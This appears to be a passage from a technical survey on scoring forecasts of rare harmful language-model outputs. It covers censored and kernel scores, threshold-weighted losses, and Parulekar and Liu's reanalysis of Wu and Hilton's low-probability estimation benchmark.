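| Censored likelihood score | 0.00036 | 0.0002 | 0 |
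| Log score on labels | 0.00036 | 0 | 0 |

### A wider choice of rules

Coarsening also lets the evaluator use any proper rule, including the Brier score and the spherical score (which divides the probability of the outcome by the length of the whole vector of probabilities). For whole texts, the log score is in practice the only option because it is local, meaning that it uses only the probability of the text that occurred. Shao and colleagues cite a proof by Bernardo (1979) that every local proper rule is the log score, up to a constant factor and a term that depends only on the outcome. The Brier score needs the probability of every possible outcome, which is infeasible to compute for whole texts but easy with twenty harm categories and "none".

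Bernardo's result requires more than two possible outcomes and covers only rules whose penalty depends on a single probability, the one assigned to the outcome that occurred. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) relaxes the second condition by giving each outcome a fixed set of neighbors and letting the penalty depend on their probabilities too. Some proper rules of this kind use only the relative probabilities within the neighborhood, so the forecaster's probabilities don't have to add up to one. For text, a natural neighborhood would be the versions of an output that differ by a word or two. A score based on these neighbors would be computable, but it would mainly test whether the forecaster had predicted the wording, which the evaluator wants to leave out.

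An evaluator can also apply weights token by token, multiplying the penalty for each token by a weight that depends only on the text before it. The weight is fixed before the token appears, so the score stays proper for the same reason as it does with a fixed weight on prompts. The evaluator could give more weight to the points where the target model either refuses or goes along with a dangerous request. If the weight stays high for the rest of the answer, the score will again reflect fluency, since most later tokens are ordinary wording.

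### Partial credit for similar content

A label is either right or wrong, while two differently worded recipes for the same poison get separate entries under the censored score, as if they had nothing in common. Kernel scores fall between the two, because they depend on how similar the forecaster's texts are to the actual output. If d(*x*, *y*) is the distance between two texts, and X and X′ are independent texts drawn from the forecaster's distribution, the kernel score is

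the average of d(X, *x*) − ½ × the average of d(X, X′).

The average of d(X, *x*) is low when the forecaster's texts tend to be close to the output *x*. On its own, this average would reward a forecaster for putting all its probability on one central text, so the score subtracts half the average distance between the forecaster's own texts to remove that incentive. The score is proper if the distance is conditionally negative definite, as the ordinary straight-line distance between points is. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that an evaluator can estimate the score without bias from a sample of the forecaster's texts, without knowing their probabilities.

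Allen and colleagues introduced threshold-weighted kernel scores, which transform both the forecast and the outcome before measuring any distance. The transformation, called the chaining function, removes differences that don't matter. If only rainfall above some threshold matters, the function replaces every lower value with the threshold itself. The score then treats a forecast of light drizzle the same as a forecast of no rain.

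For texts, the function could turn each output into a few numbers tied to the property, such as the kind of harm and how complete the instructions are, and send all harmless outputs to the same point. Two sets of instructions with the same substance would then be at distance zero whatever their wording, and a forecaster who expected nearly the right kind of harm would do better than one who expected something quite different. A forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by matching the true distribution of these features, and the score doesn't reward matching anything else. Choosing the function is the difficult part. Allen notes that a weight on a single number leads to a standard chaining function but that there is no standard choice once outcomes have several dimensions, so for text the evaluator has to design the features and defend them.

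A more serious weakness of these scores for rare harms is that they barely penalize errors about small probabilities. The simplest chaining function, which sends harmful outputs to 1 and harmless ones to 0, gives the Brier score, which has this problem. When the output is harmful, the average distance from it is 1 − *q*, half the average distance between two of the forecaster's texts is *q*(1 − *q*), and the penalty is the difference, (1 − *q*)². When the output is harmless, the same calculation gives *q*². Richer features don't help, because if a forecaster states the right harm rate but expects content at a distance of 1 from the actual content, the regret is only *p*², which is 0.00000001 at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

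Holzmann and Klar's two results suggest a way to avoid this problem. The evaluator can apply the kernel score only to harmful outputs, comparing each with the forecaster's own harmful texts, and add the log score of the yes/no event. The penalty for the mistake about content is then *p* × 1, or 0.0001, and the penalty for the hundredfold error in the rate is still 0.00036. This combination is proper and gives partial credit for content without rewarding wording. But it needs many samples, because a forecaster with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 has to write about 10,000 texts to produce one harmful text for the comparison.

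### What strict local propriety adds

A score that ignores harmless wording can't be strictly proper in the usual sense, since two forecasts that differ only in harmless wording always tie. The useful requirement is that no other ties should occur. de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, call a weighted score strictly locally proper if it meets three conditions. The penalty depends only on the probabilities that the forecast gives to outcomes with positive weight. The score is proper. And a forecast reaches the lowest expected penalty only if it gives the true probability to every set of those outcomes. (This use of "local" has nothing to do with the locality of the log score, which means that the penalty depends on one probability.)

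The censored likelihood score meets all three conditions. The conditional score fails the last one, because a forecast that misstates the probability of every harmful text by the same factor also reaches the minimum. De Punder and colleagues show that the method behind the censored score can turn any strictly proper rule into a strictly locally proper one. The method merges the outcomes with zero weight into a single outcome, in both the forecast and the observation, and then applies the rule.

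One of their examples shows what can go wrong when a weighted score is proper but depends on forecasts outside the region of interest. An outcome falls in one of three neighboring intervals, A, B and C, and only B matters. The true probabilities are 20%, 40% and 40%. The first forecast assigns 40%, 40% and 20%, which is exactly right about B. The second assigns 20%, 60% and 20%, which overstates the probability of B by half. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, the best-known weighted score for numerical outcomes, ranks the second forecast above the first. Working out the regrets gives 0.013 for the second forecast and 0.04 for the first.

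This happens because the score compares cumulative probabilities, and the cumulative probability within B includes everything the forecaster assigned to A. The problem doesn't arise when the region of interest is one end of the scale, as with rainfall above a threshold. It could arise for language models if an evaluator rated outputs from 0 to 10 for severity and used this score to focus on the middle of the scale. How a forecaster divided the remaining probability between trivial and catastrophic outputs would then affect its grade for moderate ones.

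Scores on labels are not strictly locally proper for texts, because they leave the probabilities of individual harmful texts undetermined. They can still be strictly proper for the labels, which is enough if the developer needs only label probabilities.

### Reading a fractional relevance weight

Some outputs are neither clearly relevant nor clearly irrelevant, such as a recipe with the crucial step left out. The formulas allow a weight between 0 and 1, but what would it mean for a text to be 30% relevant? De Punder and colleagues offer a concrete reading: the weight is the probability that the evaluator keeps the outcome. The evaluator tosses a biased coin, records the text with probability 0.3, and otherwise records only "irrelevant". The penalty for a text with weight 0.3,

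0.3 × (−ln Q(*x*)) + 0.7 × (−ln(1 − W(Q))),

is the average over the two results of the toss, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. W(Q) is the forecaster's probability that the evaluator will keep the next output. Nobody has to toss a coin, as the formula gives the average directly.

Fractional weights do not bring back the incentive to exaggerate. If two kinds of harm are equally common, a forecaster does best under the censored score by giving them equal probabilities, even if one has weight 1 and the other 0.5. The weights affect only how heavily the score penalizes errors about each kind.

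Fractional weights can easily let fluency affect the score again. Suppose that harmful outputs have weight 1 and occur once in 10,000 outputs, while borderline outputs have weight 0.5 and occur once in 100. The evaluator would keep 0.01% of all outputs because they are harmful and 0.5% because they are borderline, so 98% of what it keeps would be borderline text. A small weight on ordinary text is a much larger problem. If every harmless output has a weight of 0.01, an advantage of 0.01 nats per token on harmless wording, or 2 nats per output, contributes 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 nats per output to the score. That is about 55 times the penalty for the hundredfold error in the rate. The weight on ordinary text would have to be below about 0.0002 to keep that advantage from outweighing the error.

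For text, ordinary outputs should get a weight of exactly zero, contrary to common advice. Lerch and colleagues note that a 0/1 weight can't distinguish forecasts that differ only where the weight is zero, and they suggest smooth weights that are positive everywhere. That is reasonable for inflation or rainfall, where outcomes just below a threshold resemble those just above it and the forecast for each is a single curve. If a model assigns the relevance weights and never gives an exact zero, the evaluator should round small weights down to zero by a rule fixed in advance.

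### Do weighted scores help tell forecasters apart?

Lerch and colleagues argue that a proper weighted score often needs more data than the plain log score to find the better forecaster. If so, it may be a poor tool even though it is proper.

Lerch and colleagues ran 10,000 repetitions of an experiment based on a design from the 2011 paper by Diks and co-authors. The outcomes come from a standard normal distribution. One forecaster states that distribution, and the other states a Student *t* distribution with the same mean and variance but heavier tails. Lerch and colleagues test whether the forecasters differ with a Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between their scores by its estimated standard error. The weighted scores cover only outcomes below a threshold, and the sample grows as the threshold becomes more extreme, so that on average five outcomes fall below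 it.

When Lerch and colleagues tested the plain log score on the same samples as the weighted scores, it did about as well or better, and in a one-sided version of the test it did far better at extreme thresholds. The weighted scores did pick out the correct forecaster more often as the threshold became more extreme, but the sample size was increasing at the same time.

A theorem that Neyman and Pearson proved in the 1930s explains why. When one of two fully specified distributions is the true one, the likelihood ratio test is the most powerful test between them. This test sums ln f₁(*y*) − ln f₀(*y*) over all the outcomes, where f₁ and f₀ are the two forecasts. The sum is the difference between their total log scores. Every outcome, including those in the middle of the distribution, provides evidence about which forecast is true, and a weighted score discards part of that evidence.

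The theorem doesn't apply when both forecasts are wrong, so Lerch and colleagues tested that case with samples of 100. They used a normal distribution, a distribution with a heavy right tail, and an equal mixture of the two. In each test, one of the first two was the true distribution, and the mixture was compared with the other, which was the worse forecast. When the normal distribution was true, the censored score favored the mixture more often as the threshold rose. When the heavy-tailed distribution was true, raising the threshold made the score favor the mixture less often and the normal forecast more often.

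The cause is a shortage of events. If no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the censored score depends only on the probability each forecaster gave to exceeding it, and the forecaster who gave the lower probability gets the better score. The mixture has a lighter tail than the heavy-tailed forecast and a heavier one than the normal forecast. So the censored score may have succeeded in the first comparison for the same reason it failed in the second.

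Holzmann and Klar reply that these experiments don't test what weighted scores are for, which is comparing forecasts in one region while ignoring how good or bad they are elsewhere. In the comparison of the normal and *t* distributions, the forecasts differed in the center and in both tails, so evidence from outside the region happened to point to the right answer, but in other comparisons it may not.

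They illustrated this with their own simulation, which again draws outcomes from a standard normal distribution. One forecast has too heavy a left tail and the other has too heavy a right tail, but both are otherwise correct. Over the whole range the two forecasts are equally far from the truth, and tests based on the plain log score favor the first only about 2.5% of the time, as often as expected by chance. If only high outcomes matter, the first forecast is exactly right and the second is wrong. The weighted scores detect this difference, although the conditional score no longer does when the region is so extreme that few outcomes fall in it.

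The same thing happened with real data when Holzmann and Klar compared two models of daily returns on Deutsche Bank shares, one with a symmetric *t* distribution and one with a skewed version, over 1,525 forecasts. The models' plain log scores did not differ meaningfully (test statistic −0.39). On losses of more than 1%, the skewed model had the better censored score (2.38). On gains, the symmetric model scored somewhat better (−1.93).

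Holzmann and Klar also give a counterpart to the Neyman–Pearson argument. Among tests based on scores that depend only on the region, the test using the censored score is the most powerful when the two hypotheses specify the distribution only within that region. De Punder and colleagues later proved that it is the most powerful of all tests for this problem, and that the test based on the conditional score is not. When every outcome has weight 1, their theorem reduces to the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

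Each side is right about the problem it poses, but forecasts of text are much closer to the one Holzmann and Klar describe. The Neyman–Pearson argument requires a forecaster to state the exact distribution of the target model's texts, and none does. The evidence from outside the region is also mostly irrelevant. A test based on the plain log score would find a significant difference between forecasters A and B very quickly, but it would favor B, which understates the harm rate by a factor of 100. Allen notes that a weighted score may be less powerful but that a difference it does detect is easier to interpret.

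The objection about missing events still applies, and it is serious for harm. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sample of 1,000 outputs, a forecaster who says 1 in a billion beats one who states the exact rate in the 90% of samples that contain no harmful output. The censored score is still proper because it penalizes the first forecaster so heavily in the remaining samples that this forecaster does worse on average. The plain log score would not help, because its penalty for a harmless output includes the same reward for forecasting a low harm rate, along with much larger terms for wording. In the experiments with numbers, outcomes just short of the threshold gave some information about the tail. Near misses, such as answers that begin to comply and then stop, might do the same for text, but only if forecasters who misjudge them also tend to misjudge the harmful outputs.

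## Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

A forecast of a rare harm is often a single number, an estimated harm rate. If the true rate is one in a billion, a few thousand outputs are too few to check the estimate, because almost certainly none of them will be harmful. Researchers instead measure the rate once directly, on a model small enough to run billions of times, and compare estimates that take less compute with this measurement. The measured rate is called the reference probability, and it is the best available value of the true harm rate.

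The evaluator then needs a loss that says how bad it is to estimate 1 in 10 billion, or 1 in 100 million, when the reference is 1 in a billion. Following Parulekar and Liu, let *q* be the reference probability and *p* the estimate. (This reverses the letters used so far, where *p* was the truth and *q* the forecast.)

### A weight on thresholds

Suppose a developer blocks a prompt when the estimated probability of a harmful answer is above a threshold *t*. The loss is *t* for blocking a prompt that would have had a harmless answer and 1 − *t* for letting a harmful answer through, in units where the two losses add up to one. If the true probability is *q*, the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*t* from blocking and *q*(1 − *t*) from not blocking. The first minus the second is *t* − *q*, so the developer should block exactly when *q* is above *t*. An estimate *p* leads to the wrong decision only if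 *t* lies between *p* and *q*, and the mistake then adds |*t* − *q*| to the expected loss.

Developers differ in their thresholds. If ω(*t*) is the weight the evaluator gives to threshold *t*, the total cost of the wrong decisions is

B(*q*, *p*) = ∫ (*t* − *q*) ω(*t*) d*t*, taken from *q* to *p*.

When *p* is below *q*, the integral runs from the larger limit to the smaller and *t* − *q* is negative, so the two minus signs cancel and the loss is never negative.

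Nearly every proper loss for a yes/no event has this form. In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) describe every proper scoring rule as a mixture of such threshold decisions, a result they trace to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), Savage (1971) and Schervish (1989). *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) adds that a smooth loss is proper only if it has a weight function of this kind that is never negative. Choosing a smooth proper loss therefore amounts to choosing the weight function ω. The Brier score has a constant weight, so it puts most of its weight on thresholds far above any realistic harm rate. The log score has the weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is very large near zero. An evaluator of rare harms wants this "heavy reliance on extreme probability estimates",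 which Buja and colleagues treat as a known difficulty in ordinary classification.

The weight ω depends on the probability threshold, whereas outcome weighting depends on whether the output was harmful. Raising ω at a threshold of 0.001 increases the penalty on a harmful output for anyone whose estimate was below 0.001, and the penalty on a harmless output for anyone whose estimate was above it. The first increase is 999 times the second, so the two are equal in expectation when the true probability is exactly 0.001. In general, the slope of the expected loss in *p* is ω(*p*)(*p* − *q*), where *q* is the true probability, and this is zero at *p* = *q* whatever the weight. An evaluator can therefore penalize errors near zero as heavily as it likes without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate their estimate.

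### What a tenfold error costs

The choice of ω determines the loss for overestimates relative to underestimates. The table gives the loss for estimates ten times too high and ten times too low when *q* is small.

| Loss | ω(*t*) near zero | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | constant | 81*q*² | 0.81*q*² |
| Log score (regret) | 1/*t* | 6.7*q* | 1.4*q* |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1/*t*² | 1.4 | 6.7 |
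| Squared error of logarithms | none | 5.3 | 5.3 |

When the true probability is *q*, squared error penalizes an estimate of 10*q* 100 times as much as an estimate of *q*/10, because the first misses by 9*q* and the second by only 0.9*q*. For the log score, the regret of an estimate *p* at small *q* is close to *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + *p* − *q*. At *p* = 10*q* that is *q*(−2.3 + 9), or 6.7*q*, and at *p* = *q*/10 it is *q*(2.3 − 0.9), or 1.4*q*. So the log score also penalizes the overestimate more, by a factor of nearly five. This is awkward in a safety test, where underestimating a harm's probability would usually be the worse mistake.

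Itakura–Saito loss, which takes its name from a 1968 paper on speech transmission, is

*q*/*p* − ln(*q*/*p*) − 1.

The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. It penalizes underestimates more than overestimates by the same factor, which is the reverse of the log score for small probabilities. The difference grows with the size of the error: a thousandfold overestimate gives a loss of 5.9, and a thousandfold underestimate gives 992. The loss becomes infinite as the estimate approaches zero, which is a practical problem because a sampling method that finds no examples of an event returns an estimate of exactly zero.

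The order of the two arguments in the formula is easy to get wrong. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of Wu and Hilton's work, gives the formula with truth and estimate exchanged. That version would penalize overestimates more than underestimates, and it isn't proper.

Squared error of logarithms, (ln *p* − ln *q*)², treats the two errors alike and is the obvious choice for anyone used to plotting probabilities on a logarithmic scale. But it is improper, which becomes clear once the forecaster is unsure of *q*. Suppose the forecaster thinks the harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000. Its probability that the next output is harmful is the average of the two, 5.05 in 100,000. Under any loss of the general form above, that average is the best report, because the slope ω(*p*)(*p* − *q*) averages to zero there. Under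 squared error of logarithms, the best report is the average on the logarithmic scale, which is 1 in 100,000. The forecaster does best by understating the chance of harm fivefold. (With the two arguments of Itakura–Saito loss exchanged, the best report is lower still, about 2 in a million.)

No other proper loss depends only on the ratio of *p* to *q* and also treats the two errors alike. Multiplying *p* and *q* by *c* multiplies both the distance *t* − *q* and the range of integration by *c*, so the integral stays the same only if ω shrinks by a factor of *c*². The only weight that does this for every *c* is a constant times 1/*t*², which gives Itakura–Saito loss, and that loss treats the two errors differently. An evaluator who wants to penalize tenfold errors equally in both directions has to give up either exact dependence on the ratio or some of the protection that propriety gives.

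### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses with the weight

ω(*t*) = (*t* + ε)^−α.

They call it the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. Bregman divergence is the mathematical name for the regret of a proper rule. With ε = 0, the loss is half the squared error when α = 0 and the Itakura–Saito loss when α = 2. At small probabilities, α = 1 gives the log score.

The exponent α controls the asymmetry between underestimates and overestimates. Parulekar and Liu show that, apart from a power of *q*, the loss for an *m*-fold underestimate at α equals the loss for an *m*-fold overestimate at 3 − α. The log score and Itakura–Saito loss therefore have the same two numbers in opposite places. The two errors have equal loss at α = 1.5, where a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of 2.96√*q*. Above 1.5, an underestimate gives a larger loss than an overestimate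 by the same factor.

They suggest α = 1.5 for comparing estimation methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing the safety of a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. Penalties vary widely within the last range. By their formulas, a tenfold underestimate is penalized 100 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate at α = 3, about 1,750 times as heavily at α = 4, and about 350,000 times as heavily at α = 6. They also describe a more transparent method, in which the evaluator first decides how much more heavily to penalize an underestimate of a given size than an overestimate of the same size, then solves for α numerically. The evaluator has to specify a size because the ratio of the two penalties approaches one for small errors at every α.

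The threshold decisions help in choosing α. Suppose developers' thresholds are spread evenly over the powers of ten. Their combined loss at small probabilities is the log score if they all assign the same penalty to a missed harm but differ over the penalty for a false alarm. It is Itakura–Saito loss if they agree on the penalty for a false alarm but differ over the one for a missed harm. The symmetric value, α = 1.5, lies halfway between these cases, so an evaluator who treats tenfold overestimates and underestimates equally is still making an assumption about the penalties.

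Even with an asymmetric α, a forecaster has no reason to overstate a harm rate, because the best report at every α is the forecaster's average belief. The exponent only affects how badly different imperfect estimates score. A symmetric proper rule also exists for single outputs, and it needs no reference probability. Buja and colleagues derive it from boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers. The penalty is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) for a harmful output and √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a harmless one. The rule's weight function is proportional to (*t*(1 − *t*))^−1.5, so for small probabilities it matches the Parulekar and Liu loss at α = 1.5. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 would receive a penalty of about 100 for one harmful output and 0.01 for each harmless one.

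#### Comparing events of different rarity

For an error by a given factor, the loss with ε = 0 is proportional to *q*^(2 − α). At α = 1.5, a tenfold error about an event with probability 1 in 100,000 therefore costs 100 times as much as the same error about an event with probability 1 in a billion. To stop the commoner events from dominating an average over many events, Parulekar and Liu multiply each event's loss by

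*v*(*q*) = *q*^(α − 2 − γ).

With γ = 0, this exactly cancels the dependence on *q*, so only the ratio of the estimate to the true probability matters. With a positive γ and the same relative error, each tenfold drop in probability multiplies an event's weight by 10^γ.

#### Keeping zero estimates finite

The shift ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, because the weight no longer becomes infinite there. It also disturbs the cancellation, and a theorem limits by how much. Let *q*min be the smallest reference probability in the test, *m* the largest factor by which an estimate is wrong, and η the largest acceptable distortion. If γ = 0 and

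ε ≤ (*q*min / *m*) × ((1 − η)^(−1/α) − 1),

then the shift lowers the loss for any such error by at most a share η. For probabilities down to 1 in a billion, tenfold errors, a distortion of 5% and α = 1.5, the limit is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹², which is also the value that Parulekar and Liu used in their main comparison at that α.

However, the theorem does not cover an estimate of zero, which is wrong by an infinite factor and is the case the shift is meant to handle. With these values, the integral gives a zero estimate a loss of about 30 when the true probability is 1 in a billion and about 3,400 when it is 1 in 100,000. The loss is finite but no longer the same for events of different rarity. The same problem occurs, less severely, when an estimate is far too low but not zero. A thousandfold underestimate has a loss of 59 for the more common event and only 26 for the rarer one, because ε is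 larger than the estimate for the rarer event.

The size of the penalty for a zero depends on ε, which the evaluator chose for another reason. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the scores of methods that often return zero depend on ε. One can argue for penalizing a zero more when the event is more common, since missing a common event is a worse failure, but that doesn't justify the size of the penalty that ε produces.

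### The benchmark and its calibration step

Parulekar and Liu tested their loss on a benchmark that Wu and Hilton built in 2024. The event in this benchmark is that a model, given a random input, assigns its highest next-token probability to one particular token, such as a rare word fragment.

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another English words in random order, another fragments of Python code ending in a colon. In each case they drew every token independently of the others. For each model and input distribution, they ran the model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token came out on top. They then picked 256 target tokens with reference probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. (For the hexadecimal inputs, the two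 larger models had fewer than 256 such tokens, so they used all of them.)

Each estimation method could run the model only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With so few runs, plain sampling would nearly always return zero for these tokens. Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects the estimate for that bias. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the model's internal activations just before it chooses a token. QLD splits each of 65,536 recorded activations into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. QLD is accurate only if the two parts are close to independent.

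Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with Itakura–Saito loss, but many estimates were zero and would have had an infinite loss. They therefore replaced each estimate *x* with *ax*^*c* + *b*, choosing *a*, *b* and *c* separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the loss. They scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

After this step, importance sampling performed best. On the four-layer model, the two importance sampling methods had average losses of 1.48 and 1.92, and QLD had an average loss of 2.16. A single constant estimate chosen with knowledge of the answers averaged 2.62. The order was the same under squared error of logarithms, but Wu and Hilton refitted the constants for that loss.

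Parulekar and Liu object that the calibration requires the true answers, which a developer who needed the estimates would not have. Every benchmark needs the true answers for scoring, and Parulekar and Liu use them for that too, but the calibration also uses them to change the estimates. If a method always overestimates by a factor of 100, the constant *a* removes the error before scoring, and the constant *b* replaces every zero with a more reasonable value. The resulting scores measure how much information the estimates contain about the true probabilities, but not how far a developer can trust an uncalibrated estimate.

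### A ranking that depends on the asymmetry

Parulekar and Liu scored the uncalibrated estimates, using the same three models, eight input distributions and reference probabilities. They also added their own estimator, GA-AMLS, which, like QLD, works on the model's activations. It starts with 2,000 activations and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies these until there are 2,000 again, changes the copies at random so that they differ, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. For an event with a probability of 1 in a billion, this takes about 23 rounds.

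The table gives the average losses over the eight input distributions, with γ = 0. ITGIS and MHIS are Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods.

| Estimator | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,020, 860 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

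With the symmetric loss (α = 1.5), GA-AMLS has the lowest average on the one-layer and four-layer models and is about level with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD has the lowest average on all three. The averages alone would be weak evidence, since a few extreme errors can dominate them. For example, GA-AMLS has an average loss of about 1,180 at α = 2 on the English words with the one-layer model, and a single estimate 300,000 times too low among 256 tokens would be enough to produce that. But the ranking also reverses when we compare the two methods on each of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. GA-AMLS has the lower loss in 20 of them at α = 1.5, and QLD has the lower loss in all 24 at α = 2.

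GA-AMLS estimates are centered near the truth but widely scattered, and some are far too low. QLD estimates are less scattered, but almost all are too high. Parulekar and Liu describe this upward bias as a safeguard against missed harms, and at α = 2 the loss penalizes it only lightly. On the Python inputs ending in a colon, QLD's loss for the one-layer model is 5.3, about what it would be if every estimate were 550 times too high. A developer who used such estimates to decide which behaviors to investigate would get many false alarms.

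Importance sampling ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but last in Parulekar and Liu's. A large part of the reason is that calibration no longer corrected its estimates of zero. At α = 2, with the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, one zero estimate for a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a loss of about 30 million, which adds over 100,000 to the average for 256 tokens. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results. The change in rank shows only that importance sampling estimates are less usable without a correction, not that they contain less information than QLD's.

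The comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD is fairly stable in other respects. The results at α = 1.5 held when ε varied over four orders of magnitude, and those at α = 2 held for every ε at or above the value used in the table. When Parulekar and Liu ran both methods five times on each of 264 targets, differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors, so the errors come from the methods and not from unlucky draws. However, GA-AMLS used much more computation, taking 408 seconds for one estimate on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD.

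These results do not show which estimator a developer should use on a real product. All three models are tiny, and Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether the same pattern of errors holds at modern scale. The inputs are random tokens rather than prompts a person might write. ARC points out that single-token events are unrealistic because a developer worried about a particular token could block it, whereas the behaviors that matter involve long outputs or actions in the world. The lesson about losses does carry over to real harms. Changing one exponent from one reasonable setting to another reversed the ranking of the two best methods, so an evaluator should fix the asymmetry before seeing the results and give the reasons for it.

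### When the reference is noisy

The reference probabilities are estimates too. At a probability of 1 in a billion, 2³² inputs produce about 4.3 hits on average. The count varies by roughly its square root, so the reference has a relative error of about 48%. At 1 in 100 million the error is 15%, and at 1 in 10 million it is 5%. These errors are small compared with the estimators' errors, which typically vary from token to token by a factor of 4 to 1,000. But the reference errors are largest for the rarest events, which a positive γ weights most heavily.

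Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison after excluding tokens with fewer than 20 hits, and then those with fewer than 50. With α = 1.5 and γ = 0, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently, especially on the two-layer model. Its advantage is concentrated among the rarer tokens. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because GA-AMLS also did better on tokens with 50 to 200 hits, where the reference is accurate to about 14% or better. Its losses on those tokens were 16, 21 and 12 on the three models, compared with 73, 51 and 45 for QLD. For tokens with over 2,000 hits, QLD was better on the two larger models.

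Choosing the tokens by their reference probabilities also introduces a bias. A token needs at least five hits for its reference probability to reach 1 in a billion. If its true probability is exactly 1 in a billion, it gets that many 43% of the time. In those cases it averages 6.2 hits, so its reference probability is 45% too high on average, and a perfect estimator would appear to underestimate it. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using one set of samples to choose the tokens and another to measure their probabilities.

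#### How the cancelling weight brings back an incentive

The weight *v*(*q*) can also create an incentive to misestimate probabilities if the evaluator computes it from a noisy reference, a problem that Parulekar and Liu do not discuss. They argue that because the weight doesn't depend on the estimate, "it does not create an incentive to misestimate any individual probability". That is correct if the reference is exact and the forecaster knows its value.

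Let *r* be the measured reference, which varies around the true probability *q*. The weighted loss is *v*(*r*) B(*r*, *p*), and its slope in *p* is *v*(*r*) ω(*p*)(*p* − *r*). Averaged over the possible values of *r*, the slope is zero at

*p* = (average of *v*(*r*) *r*) / (average of *v*(*r*)).

This is the formula for the best report under outcome weighting, with the measured reference as the outcome. If *v* is constant, the best report is the average of *r*, which is the true probability. Otherwise the best report shifts toward the values of *r* that get more weight. The weight function ω cancels out of the formula, so changing ε does not change the best report.

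As an illustration, suppose that an event's true probability corresponds to 4 hits but the count is equally likely to come out as 2 or 6, a relative error of 50%. With α = 1.5 and γ = 0, the weight is 1/√*r* and the best report corresponds to

(√2 + √6) / (1/√2 + 1/√6) ≈ 3.46 hits,

which is 13% too low. Raising γ to 1 lowers the best report to 2.65 hits, or 34% too low. With α = 4 and γ = 0, the weight increases with *r*, and the best report is 5.6 hits, or 40% too high.

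The effect is larger, and occurs even with an exact reference, if the forecaster is itself unsure of the true probability. For the forecaster who thinks 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely, the best report with α = 1.5 and γ = 0 is 1 in 100,000, the same fivefold understatement as under squared error of logarithms. With α = 2 and γ = 1, a setting meant to give the rarest harms more weight, the best report is about 2 in a million, which is 25 times too low.

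The exception is α = 2 + γ, which makes the exponent of the weight zero. Parulekar and Liu report results for four combinations of α and γ, of which two meet this condition (α = 2 with γ = 0, and α = 4 with γ = 2) and two do not (α = 1.5 with γ = 0, and α = 2 with γ = 1). The incentive probably had little effect on their published rankings, because they tuned their estimator with squared error and Itakura–Saito loss, neither of which has a weight that depends on the reference. The incentive would matter more if a developer trained a forecaster on the weighted loss.

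Measuring the weight and the reference on separate samples removes the part of the problem caused by noise, but not the part caused by the forecaster's own uncertainty, because the weight still depends on the true probability. If honest reports matter most, the evaluator can use Itakura–Saito loss, with a small ε added to keep it finite at zero, and accept its asymmetry. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep α = 1.5 without the cancelling weight, but then an error about an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 counts 100 times as much as the same relative error at 1 in a billion.

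## Scoring from a limited number of outputs

Wu and Hilton could measure their reference probabilities because their models were small enough to run billions of times. A developer with a large model has far fewer outputs and may have to compare forecasters on those alone. Most of the evidence that a forecast is too low comes from harmful outputs, and the sample may not contain any.

### How many outputs separate two forecasters

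Let *p* again be the true harm rate and *q* the forecast. Suppose that *p* is 1 in 100,000. Forecaster A says so, and forecaster B says 1 in a million. (The numbers here and below are illustrations unless a source is named.) On a harmful output, B's log penalty is higher than A's by ln 10, or 2.30 nats. On a harmless output, B's penalty is lower by about 0.000009. A's average lead per output is therefore

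0.00001 × 2.30 − 0.000009 ≈ 0.000014 nats.

The difference varies a great deal from output to output, with a standard deviation of about √(0.00001 × 2.30²) ≈ 0.0073. Over *n* outputs the standard error of the mean difference is 0.0073/√*n*. A's average lead reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for a meaningful difference, when

*n* = (2 × 0.0073 / 0.000014)² ≈ 1.1 million.

A sample of that size contains about 11 harmful outputs on average. Because that number varies by chance, A's lead passes the threshold only about half the time. B scores better in under 2% of such samples. With 100,000 outputs, B scores better whenever no harmful output appears, which happens 37% of the time.

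The number of harmful outputs matters more than the total number of outputs. If the true rate is 1 in a billion and B again understates it tenfold, the evaluator still needs about 11 harmful outputs, but has to draw about 11 billion outputs to get them. Smaller errors take more harmful outputs to detect, about 51 if a forecaster understates the rate by a factor of two.

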